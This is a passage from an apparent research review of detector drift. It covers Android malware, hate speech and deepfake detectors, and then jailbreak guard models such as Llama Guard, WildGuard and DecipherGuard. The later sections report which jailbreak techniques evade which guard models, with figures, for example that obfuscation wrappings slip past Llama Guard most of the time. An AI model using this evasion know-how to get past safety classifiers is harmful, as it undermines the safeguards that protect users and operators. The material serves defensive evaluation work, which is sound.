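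| Detector | Held-back months of 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 98.3% (2.7%) | 49.5% (1.9%) | 35.9% (1.3%) |
| Neural network | 97.5% (2.6%) | 48.1% (4.0%) | 35.6% (1.1%) |
| XGBoost | 97.8% (3.0%) | 46.2% (2.1%) | 31.9% (1.7%) |
| Linear classifier | 95.2% (4.1%) | 44.4% (4.7%) | 30.1% (1.3%) |

All four detectors at first missed almost no malware, then about half of it, and later about two-thirds, with little difference between types of classifier.

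Over the same period, false positive rates stayed low, and by the later years were lower than at the start. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. Operators hear about false alarms through complaints, but missed attacks often go unnoticed, so a detector can lose most of its value without any visible change in its behavior.

Some of the loss may come from the threshold. Between the two later periods, LightGBM's average AUC rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78, while its detection rate fell from 49.5% to 35.9%. It still ranked malicious apps above harmless ones at least as well as before, but more malicious apps scored below a threshold suited to 2014. The neural network and the linear classifier showed the same pattern. Lowering the threshold would have recovered some of those detections but caused more false alarms. Even so, LightGBM's AUC of 0.78 was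 far below its initial 0.996.

The decline was also uneven. F1 scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute the drops to large changes in the apps, though a shortage of malware may also have contributed. They aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, but could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025. Scarcer malware lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if the detector is no worse at recognising malware. It does not affect the detection rates in the table in this way.

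LightGBM's detection rate followed a different pattern on API Graph, an older collection, than on LAMDA. After training on apps from 2012, the detector caught 77.6% of the malware from 2013 and 52.3% of the malware from 2014. Its detection rate then levelled off, averaging 55.0% over the next four years.

### Change within families and the arrival of new ones

These losses could occur because known families change until their old features no longer identify them, or because new families appear. Jailbreak detectors need a different remedy for each problem, since more examples of a known family help only with the first.

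Haque and colleagues measured change within families by comparing each family's features from one period to the next. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of features two groups share divided by the number found in either. Only ten families appeared in every year the collection covers between 2013 and 2024. Six of them stayed fairly steady. Three others, umpay, fakeapp and dnotua, changed a great deal, especially around 2017 and 2018, when the detectors also did badly.

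The number of families seen for the first time grew over the years, as did the number of malicious apps with no apparent relatives, of which the collection contains more than 150,000. Since only ten of 1,380 families lasted the whole period and most of those were stable, turnover among families probably explains more of the long-run loss than change within them. The similarity scores aren't enough to confirm this, because they describe the apps but don't show which ones the detectors missed. Zaro's held-out-family tests are still more direct evidence that new families are the harder problem.

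Haque and colleagues also tried CADE, a method meant to recognise apps unlike those in the training data. It trains a neural network to place members of the same family close together and different families far apart. A new app's distance from the centre of the nearest family shows how unusual it is. They scaled this distance by how much members of that family normally vary, and marked an app as drifted if the result was above 3.5. The drifted apps lay much further from the centres than the rest, which was inevitable because they were selected by distance. It would be more useful to know how often the detector was wrong about the apps above and below the threshold.

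### Features that last longer

If some features go out of date faster than others, a detector built on the durable ones should last longer. TESSERACT offers a small test of this, because two of its three detectors, DREBIN and the deep network, start from the same features. DREBIN's linear classifier tends to rely heavily on a few features that worked very well on the training data. The deep network combines features into patterns, and Pendlebury and colleagues think this is the likely reason it aged better. With each detector's best training mixture, the network had a modest advantage, with an AUT of 0.65 compared with 0.62 for DREBIN.

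MaMaDroid shows that intuition can be a poor guide to which features will last. It decayed fastest, even though it relied on how an app's functions call one another, which seems a deeper property than a list of permissions. Pendlebury and colleagues suspect that it had learned relations that soon stopped separating malicious apps from harmless ones.

Haque and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features behind it, to list the 100 features that mattered most to a detector's decisions each month. The Jaccard distance between neighbouring months' lists, which is 1 minus their similarity, was usually close to 0.9, meaning that only about 18 features appeared on both. Chance alone could explain much of this turnover, because each list ranked thousands of features using only 100 test apps. If the turnover is real, it would suggest that few features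 stay important for long, leaving a detector little to rely on. In API Graph, where detection held up better, the lists became more alike over time.

Probes depend on a similar assumption about a language model's activations. The malware results don't rule that assumption out, but they are a reason to test it over time.

### Setting unfamiliar inputs aside

A detector can also be set up to pass low-confidence cases to a person instead of classifying them. Pendlebury and colleagues tested a version of this based on Transcend, an earlier method for detecting when a malware classifier has gone out of date. They set a confidence threshold that three-quarters of the detector's earlier mistakes fell below, and quarantined any new app below it for someone to inspect.

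The method raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.577 to 0.717 and quarantined 10,283 apps, or about one in seven. It lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.317 to 0.280 and quarantined 3,595 apps. When MaMaDroid was trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, the method raised its AUT from 0.527 to 0.683 but quarantined a third of all apps.

DREBIN's gain comes partly from how the score is calculated. The score presumably covers only the apps that the detector still judges, so handing the hard ones to a person raises it without improving the detector. MaMaDroid's failure points to a deeper weakness. The method works if a detector is less confident when it is wrong, but the detector will confidently misclassify a new family that looks just like harmless software, so those apps will never be quarantined.

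Kan and colleagues adapted Transcendent, the successor to Transcend, to deep neural networks. Time may be the practical obstacle to using this approach in a chatbot. An app store can hold an app for a day or two while someone reviews it, but a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds.

### Labelling a small share of new apps

The cheapest large improvement came from active learning. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues took the apps about which the detector was least certain, added them to the training set with their correct labels, and retrained it. The results over 24 months were:

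| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled | DREBIN, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 50% | 35,988 | 0.817 | 0.679 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

For DREBIN, labelling about 30 apps a month gave more than half of the improvement that came from labelling every app, and labelling 5% of the apps gave 85% of it. Going beyond 10% added very little. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that pace, 709 labels spread over two years take about nine days of work in total. Inspecting DREBIN's quarantined apps would take more than 120 days for about the same AUT, and labelling every app would take 900 days.

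Even when retrained each month on all the data, DREBIN scored 0.818, compared with 0.91 under cross-validation. Some of that gap probably comes from malware that appears and does its damage between monthly updates. The figures may also slightly overstate how well active learning works. Antivirus verdicts on a new app often change, and take about a year to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues used settled verdicts, which a company labelling this month's apps would not have.

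Selecting apps by a detector's uncertainty, whether for labelling or quarantine, is a poor way to find families that it misclassifies with high confidence. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner combined active learning with contrastive learning, which, like CADE, trains a network to put similar apps close together and different ones far apart. Distance from the training set then offers a second way to choose apps for labelling, since an app from a new family may lie far from every training app even when the classifier's confidence is high.

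A detector that learns only from the newest examples may get worse at recognising older ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Haque and colleagues report that Chen, Ding and Wagner did not address this problem, and that the more resilient methods in earlier work by Rahman and colleagues replayed old examples during each update. Replay requires more storage and computing, but old malware doesn't go away. The ten families that lasted through LAMDA were already circulating in 2013, and a detector retrained only on this year's new examples could start to miss them.

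## Hate speech and deepfake detectors, from 2017 to 2026

Researchers disagree about what counts as hate speech. Some include any personal attack, while others include only abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group. Antivirus companies, by contrast, broadly agree about what malware is, even though they may take a year to settle on a verdict about a new app. Standards for hate speech also change over time, as do the meanings of words. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult.

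A hate speech detector can therefore fail because people have started to write different things, or because whoever labels the test data defines hate speech differently. Jailbreak detectors have the same problem, since companies decide which requests are harmful enough to refuse and can change their minds.

### Tests on other teams' data

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, trained four kinds of classifier on each of four datasets, one of comments by Wikipedia editors and three of tweets. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the choice of classifier made little difference. The best and worst macro F1 scores on each dataset were no more than 0.07 apart. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and ordinary text.

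They then tested six detectors, each trained on the data its developers had used, on the other datasets. Scores fell from 0.70–0.86 to 0.11–0.51. Three of the detectors trained on tweets scored 0.11 to 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments. About 12% of those comments are personal attacks, so a detector that flagged every comment would score about 0.11. The three detectors must therefore have flagged most of the ordinary comments.

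Some of this is a disagreement about labels. One of the Twitter datasets has a separate category for tweets that are offensive but not hateful, and Gröndahl and colleagues ran five detectors on those tweets. Four of them labelled between 60% and 77% of the tweets as hate, which may have been correct by the standards of their own training data. The fifth labelled only 11% as hate, but on average over 40% of the words in each tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to treat unknown words as harmless. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the choice of data and labelling criteria matters more than the choice of classifier.

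Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, reduced the disagreement by merging each dataset's categories into one, abuse. They trained the same classifier on six datasets. Between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a purely random sample would contain very little abuse, and researchers have to boost the share somehow. The creators of three of the datasets started from a random sample and added to it. The creators of the other three went looking for topics that attract abuse. The difference was large:

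| How researchers collected the datasets | Macro F1 on the same dataset | Macro F1 on the others in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample with extra abuse | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| Chosen topics | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The two largest datasets in the first group come from Wikipedia and Twitter, yet detectors trained on one and tested on the other scored less than 4 points below detectors trained on the dataset they were tested on. A detector can therefore work nearly as well on a new source of text, at least if both datasets use a similar, broad category and neither focuses on a few topics.

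The most popular dataset in the field, which Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, centers on a few topics. Many of its roughly 16,000 tweets are about women as football commentators, and "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a detector on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset cut the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.75. One account also posted 99% of the racist tweets, and two posted more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a detector could do well by learning how three people write.

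### Correcting a dataset with too few authors

In the same year as Wiegand's paper, Arango, Pérez and Poblete's *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* examined two detectors with reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. It reproduced both scores and found that a mistake had inflated each. The first detector's developers had extracted its features from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The second detector's developers had duplicated the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Without these mistakes, the scores were 0.73 and 0.80. When no user's tweets appeared in both sets, the scores were 0.44 and 0.35, and the second detector caught less than 4% of the hateful tweets.

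Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the training data. They limited each author to 250 tweets per category and added hateful tweets from another dataset, which left 7,006 tweets, about half the original number. They tested both detectors on a separate collection of 9,000 tweets:

| Detector and training data | Detection rate | False positive rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, original data | 12.5% | 4.1% | 0.48 |
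| First, repaired data | 64.4% | 57.6% | 0.52 |
| Second, original data | 13.2% | 6.5% | 0.47 |
| Second, repaired data | 87.3% | 67.5% | 0.54 |

Arango and colleagues present this as a substantial improvement, mainly because F1 on hateful tweets rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 and 0.62. But 42% of the test tweets are hateful, so a detector that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.59. The repaired detectors catch far more hate largely because they flag far more tweets overall. The experiment is good evidence that the original detectors had learned to recognise authors, but weak evidence that a better spread of authors was enough to fix them.

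Later work further supports the idea that varied training data helps. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, found that detectors trained on a combination of datasets were more robust than those trained on one, even when the total amount of data was the same. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020) added machine-generated sentences to each training set. On other datasets, the detection rate rose by an average of 183%, from a low base, and precision rose by 3.5%.

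### Hate speech over time

Contro l'odio, an Italian web service launched in 2018, maps hostile tweets about migrants, Muslims and Roma. Its detector learned from tweets from 2017 and then had to classify new ones every day. To find out how such a detector ages, researchers trained two on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. One was a support vector machine. The other was AlBERTo, a language model trained on Italian tweets, which did somewhat better. These are AlBERTo's results, with false positive rates calculated from the other figures:

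| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets labelled hateful | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| F1 on hateful tweets | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 60% | 22% |
| Detection rate | 54% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 24% |

AlBERTo's F1 fell by about 40% in five months, but this is very weak evidence that the detector got worse. It caught a larger share of the hateful tweets in February than in September. Hateful tweets made up a smaller share of the February data, which would have cut precision to 23% even if AlBERTo's detection and false positive rates had not changed. The support vector machine's F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.26 for the same reason.

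It isn't clear why the share of hateful tweets fell so much. The same group of people labelled every month's sample, but they may have applied their guidelines inconsistently as the tweets came to look less like the examples in the guidelines. If so, part of the apparent change in the tweets came from how they were labelled.

Recent training data helped. The topics of hostile tweets followed the news and usually changed from one month to the next. Training AlBERTo on about 10,000 tweets from September to January, instead of the older ones, raised its F1 in February from 0.33 to 0.43. Its false positive rate fell from 24% to 9%, but the share of hateful tweets it caught also fell, from 71% to 54%. Adding the older tweets to the recent ones lowered F1 slightly. The recent tweets had newer topics and a share of hateful tweets closer to February's, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

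A detector can also do badly on text older than its training data. *ParsHate* (2026) covers Persian posts from 2013 to 2022, and a language model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023 did worse on the earlier years. Training on all the years gave steadier results. Android malware detectors showed the opposite pattern, probably because old malware families keep circulating. Hate speech topics may be more likely to fade, which would make this year's posts a poor guide to those from ten years ago.

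### HateCheck

A single score on a mixed dataset doesn't show what a detector gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote 29 sets of short sentences, with each set testing one ability. Eighteen sets contain different expressions of hate, such as threats or dehumanising language. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, including statements that quote hate speech to condemn it. The researchers chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate.

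They tested two versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification, each fine-tuned on a different Twitter dataset. They also tested two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja:

| Detector | Accuracy on 2,563 hateful sentences | Accuracy on 1,165 harmless sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first dataset | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
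| BERT, second dataset | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |

Flagging every sentence as hateful would be 68.8% accurate, better than three of the four detectors. Perspective had the best overall score but correctly classified only 4% of the sentences that reject a hateful idea, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. It seems to have flagged the hateful phrase without accounting for the negation.

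The two versions of BERT differed only in their training data, but they did worse on different groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group mentioned, the first version was right 35% of the time for women and 71% for disabled people, while the second was right 52% and 37% of the time. A jailbreak detector could have the same weakness if it recognises a wrapping only when the payload is of a familiar kind.

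HateCheck largely avoids the dispute over labels by leaving out disputed cases. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and dropped 173 sentences after checking how well annotators agreed on them. They also warn that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one specific weakness. Because its sentences are fixed, HateCheck also can't measure how well a detector performs as language changes.

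### Four rounds of examples written to fool the detector

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of adversarial training in which people, rather than an algorithm, write the adversarial examples. The researchers trained a first hate speech detector on 468,928 examples from 11 public datasets. A team of 20 trained people then wrote new examples, both hateful and harmless, to make it give the wrong answer. The researchers added these to the training data, trained a new detector, and asked the team to fool that one.

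In the first round, people could write whatever they thought would work. In the second, they received a list of weaknesses known from earlier research. From the second round on, they also wrote slightly altered versions of half of the examples to reverse the correct label, pairing a hateful sentence with a harmless one or vice versa. In the third and fourth rounds, they based their examples on real hateful posts, and in the fourth each person also focused on one target group.

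| Round | New examples | Share that fooled the current detector | Agreement about labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | not reported |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 0.52 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha fell sharply once people started working from real posts, so some of the detectors' later "mistakes" may be cases where people would also disagree. The detectors misclassified implicit hostility 46% of the time and threats 18% of the time, and people also tend to disagree most about implicit hostility.

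Vidgen and colleagues kept back a tenth of each round as a test set. In round 2 they had noticed that scores dropped substantially on examples by people whose writing was not in the training data, so they made sure that about half of each test set came from such people. The macro F1 scores were:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
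| Public datasets and round 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Training on round 1 greatly improved the detector's performance on that round and helped on round 2, but brought no improvement on rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 raised the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by 14 points each, before the detector had trained on any examples from them. Adding round 3 then raised the round 4 score by only one more point.

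The rounds were about the same size, so the number of examples can't explain this. A detector trained only on round 2's roughly 8,000 examples scored 0.75 on round 4, while one trained only on round 1 scored 0.52. The round 2 detector also beat one trained on round 4 itself, which scored 0.70, and was almost as good as the best detector in the table. The list of weaknesses probably made the second round's examples more varied, and the pairs with opposite labels made it harder to rely on single words.

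Some of the gain may come from similarities between the rounds. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all contain the same kind of pairs, written by the same small team under similar guidelines, so rounds 3 and 4 were not entirely new to a detector trained on round 2. In jailbreak terms, they may be closer to variants than to new attack families. Vidgen and colleagues also gave the round 2 examples a hundred times their normal weight when they first added them. A detector trained on the same data without extra weighting scored 0.72 on round 4 instead of 0.75.

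On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the fourth, which did almost equally well on hateful and harmless sentences. But HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because the fourth detector had in effect been trained on the same kinds of examples, though mostly different sentences. The list of weaknesses in round 2 overlapped heavily with those HateCheck tests, and Vidgen and colleagues found 21 examples in their data that matched HateCheck sentences apart from capitals and punctuation.

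### Hard examples and ordinary posts

In a tougher check, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models, including the detectors from the four rounds, on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The posts came from a Singaporean dataset unrelated to the project. The first round's detector had an average macro F1 of 0.60. The later ones, which had trained on more of the hard examples, scored 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59. Their large gains on HateCheck and on the project team's own test sets did not carry over to the Reddit posts. A model's rank on HateCheck also did not predict its rank on these posts. The correlation was −0.27, with a margin of error that included zero.

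Most of the 20 models also got lower F1 scores on hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017. As with the Italian tweets, this could be at least partly because hateful posts became rarer. Their share fell from about half to about 30%, judging by the score of a model that flagged nothing.

The result shows that hard examples may not help with ordinary drift. It doesn't show that they are useless against people trying to fool a detector, because these Reddit posts weren't written to do that. Other evidence is more favourable. When *DefVerify* (2024) compared detectors trained on six hate speech datasets, Vidgen's data gave better results. Cutting its hateful examples from 17,740 to 1,687, while keeping all the harmless ones, made the detector clearly worse on other datasets. The data seems to have been useful partly because it had many varied hateful examples. It is harder to say how much it helped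 that they were written to fool a detector.

### Deepfakes and new generators

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that AI has generated or altered. Whether something is a deepfake is much less a matter of opinion than whether it is hateful, though it can be hard to tell. Deepfake detectors look for traces left by the generator, the program that made the fake. A new generator can leave different traces, so it tests these detectors in much the same way that a new attack family tests a jailbreak detector.

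In the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, Facebook and its partners offered $1 million in prizes and released more than 100,000 videos, with fakes made by several methods. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that the organisers tested entries on videos participants never saw. According to *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021), 2,265 teams took part and the best accuracy was 82.56%. This score was on the public test set, where teams could see their results during the competition and adjust their detectors. On the hidden test set, which included videos from the internet, the winning entry's accuracy was only about 65%. Some of the difference probably comes from tuning to the public scores and some from unfamiliar kinds of video, so new generators can't account for all of it.

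Four years later, the gap between academic tests and real material was wider. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, drawn from 88 websites and 52 languages. They used this material to test open-source detectors that had AUCs close to 1 on their developers' datasets. On average, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. No detector scored above 0.58, which means they had almost no ability to tell real from fake.

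Disputed labels can explain very little of this. When the leader of the labelling team rechecked a tenth of the items, one label was real and the other fake for 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio and none of the images. However, the team had left out anything it couldn't decide on, so the remaining labels look more certain than they would for the material as a whole.

A bigger complication is that every item was included because someone had found it suspicious. People rarely check obvious fakes or obviously genuine videos, so the collection is harder to classify than the full content of a website would be. Many of the older datasets also consist of tidy footage of single faces, while this one has crowds, political speeches and videos people filmed of themselves. The detectors therefore faced new generators, harder cases and unfamiliar footage at the same time.

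Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the open-source detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the remaining 40%. The detectors recovered some of their lost performance but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The best commercial detectors beat the original open-source ones but also fell short of the analysts. The audio comparison favours the commercial products because, when the team couldn't trace a recording to a reliable source, it labelled the recording fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

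The improvement shows that adding recent fakes to the training data helps with other fakes from the same year. It doesn't show that training on more generators helps with one that didn't exist yet, because the popular generators of 2024 probably produced fakes in both the training and test data. Showing that would require a held-out-family test with each generator as a family, but fakes found on social media seldom come with a record of which generator made them.

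## The first jailbreak detectors and the attack types they missed, 2023 to 2025

Researchers who generate their own jailbreaks know which technique produced each one, so they can measure how well a detector handles each attack type. Studies that did this in 2025 report detection rates from below 3% to 100%. Much of that variation depends on whether the detector had learned to recognize harmful requests or the text used to disguise them, and on which attacks each study counted as new.

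### What the early guard models learned from

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for many later guard models. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected and used a Llama model to write a mix of compliant answers and refusals. Meta's red team (staff who attack the company's own models to find weaknesses) labelled all 13,997 prompts and their answers. Just over half of the prompts were safe. The rest fell into six categories, ranging from 3,915 prompts about planning crimes to 89 about suicide and self-harm.

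Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three-quarters of this data. Llama Guard takes as input a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's prompt or the model's answer. It starts its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. A company can edit the list of categories without retraining the model.

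Meta's other early detector, Prompt Guard, is much smaller and classifies only prompts. It labels them benign, jailbreak or injection (instructions that an outsider has planted in material the language model reads). According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the training data combined public datasets, synthetic injections and attacks from tests of earlier versions. Meta acknowledges there that the detector is not immune to adaptive attacks.

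In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one guard model to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Their training data includes more than 22,000 stand-alone prompts in the style of jailbreaks, split almost evenly between harmful and harmless. Flagging every prompt in a familiar jailbreak style would get about half of these wrong, so the guard model has to learn something about the underlying request too.

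| | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 86 million, plus 192 million for its vocabulary | 7 billion |
| Training data | About 10,500 prompts with answers | Public and synthetic prompts, red-team attacks | 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 with answers |
| Labels | Safe or unsafe, with six categories | Benign, jailbreak or injection | Harmful prompt, harmful answer, refusal |
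| Reads | Prompt or answer | Prompt | Prompt and answer |

The scores published with these releases are now mainly of historical interest. Llama Guard's precision on prompts, averaged over all detection rates, was 0.945 on the quarter of the data that Inan and colleagues had held back from training, but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. The held-back data was chosen at random, so it resembled the training data. Part of the difference may also come from the measure, which falls when harmful prompts are rarer.

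Rao and colleagues compared guard models on plain requests and on jailbreaks. These are the F1 scores for recognising harmful prompts:

| Guard model | Plain prompts | Jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, following written instructions | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.92 | 0.86 |

WildGuard had an advantage because the same process generated its training data and its test prompts. But training on similar jailbreaks explains only part of its lead. When Rao and colleagues retrained it without the synthetic jailbreak-style prompts, its score on jailbreaks fell to 0.77, still far above Llama Guard 2's. The rest may come from its other training data, or from a definition of harm that matched the test labels.

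The WildGuard paper also tested the guard models as live filters in front of a chatbot. WildGuard cut the attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%, and Llama Guard 2 cut it only to 53.1%. The jailbreaks in this test also came from the process that produced WildGuard's training data. WildGuard raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 0.4%, which was a single refusal in a test with only 250 such prompts.

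Meta has since replaced both of its detectors with newer versions. Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation describes the current version, Prompt Guard 2, which has only two labels, benign and malicious. Like the first version, it reads prompts but not answers. The original Prompt Guard is still available, and its download page, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists about 4.5 million downloads. Most of the 2025 studies below used Llama Guard 3.

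### Familiar requests in unfamiliar wrappings

In a preliminary check for *AdaptiveGuard* in September 2025, Yang, Fu and colleagues gave 100 plain unsafe prompts to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which flagged 72% of them. They then applied three published attack techniques separately to every prompt, and the detection rate dropped to 50%, 20% and 12%.

The payloads were the same throughout, so the wrappings must account for the difference. The drops are too large to be chance, even with only 100 prompts per technique. It is less certain that these attacks were absent from Llama Guard's training data, which Meta has not published. The check included no harmless prompts, so it gives no false positive rate.

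The same team ran a much larger test in *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), applying ten jailbreak techniques to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 81.6% of the plain prompts and 57.5% of the jailbreaks. The detection rate of OpenAI's moderation service fell further, from 76.6% to 39.2%.

Llama Guard caught 57.5% of attacks on average across the ten techniques. Three of them, which the paper groups together as obfuscation, usually kept it from recognising the request, and it caught only 2.6%, 4.8% and 32.7% of those attacks. To average 57.5%, it must have caught about 76% of attacks using the other seven, only some 5 points below its rate on plain prompts.

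DecipherGuard, the team's own detector, adds to Llama Guard a step that turns obfuscated prompts back into plain English and fine-tuning on 940 jailbreaks. It caught 94.1% of the attacks, but the 940 jailbreaks used the same ten techniques as the test and drew on the same pool of payloads, so that figure measures detection of known attack families. The conversion step alone raised detection from 57.7% to 76.2% without any training, but it handles only the three techniques its designers wrote it for.

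The improvement also came with more false alarms. Yang and colleagues report a combined score based on the detection rate D and the false positive rate F:

score = √(D × (1 − F))

The calculated false alarm rate is about 0.1% for Llama Guard and 1.1% for DecipherGuard, or roughly 2 and 22 false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts were ordinary instructions from a public training set, so harmless prompts on sensitive topics would probably trigger more false alarms.

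AdaptiveGuard measures how far each prompt lies from its training data, as CADE does for malware, and retrains on the prompts that look unfamiliar. It flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks from outside its original training data as unfamiliar, and typically needed only two rounds of updates to reach its best detection rate on a new attack. This is evidence that it recovers quickly, but it doesn't show that the detector would have classified the first few attacks as harmful.

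### A classifier trained on jailbreaks

Results were much better for a detector that had learned from jailbreaks themselves. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT on a collection of 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts. With random splits, it caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks. They then left out one type of jailbreak at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing type:

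| Held-out type | Broader group | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 96% | 0.99 |
| Character role play | Pretending | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 92% | 0.99 |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct an attack type is, the more likely the detector is to miss it. This is plausible and fits Zaro's finding that detectors caught a new kind of network attack when a close relative was in the training data, but the evidence is limited. Three of the five types belong to one group, so the detector always trained on close relatives of those three. The pattern therefore depends mostly on one type, ethical appeal, for which Hawkins and colleagues had labelled only ten examples by hand.

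Other classifiers labelled most of the jailbreaks by type, with just over 80% accuracy. Some examples of each "held-out" type therefore probably stayed in the training data under another label, which would make the test easier. The held-out types also came from the same collections as the rest, so the detectors had trained on jailbreaks from those sources even when the technique was new to them.

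Even so, a detection rate of 92% on the hardest type is far above Llama Guard's 12%. The most likely reason is that the two detectors had learned different things. Both example jailbreaks printed by Hawkins and colleagues are wrappings with no payload, so a detector could recognise them only by their wrapping. Many wrappings also share words such as "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines", so a detector that has learned these words can recognise a new type of jailbreak that uses them.

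The advantage may not extend to attacks that look very different. Hawkins and colleagues left out jailbreaks in other languages and those made of seemingly random characters, so their test provides little evidence about the kinds of attack on which Llama Guard did worst.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

The most striking figures on new attacks come from Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. In November 2025 he reported tests of ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public datasets, and 145 were new prompts written for the study. The table shows six of the guard models. The last column covers harmless prompts from both sets:

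| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Gap, in points | Harmless prompts correctly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
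| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |

The gap is a poor main measure of a guard model, because a detector that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Young argues for using it that way, which would make Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B the best of the ten, but that model's performance isn't far from random. It flagged about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and refused about a quarter of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

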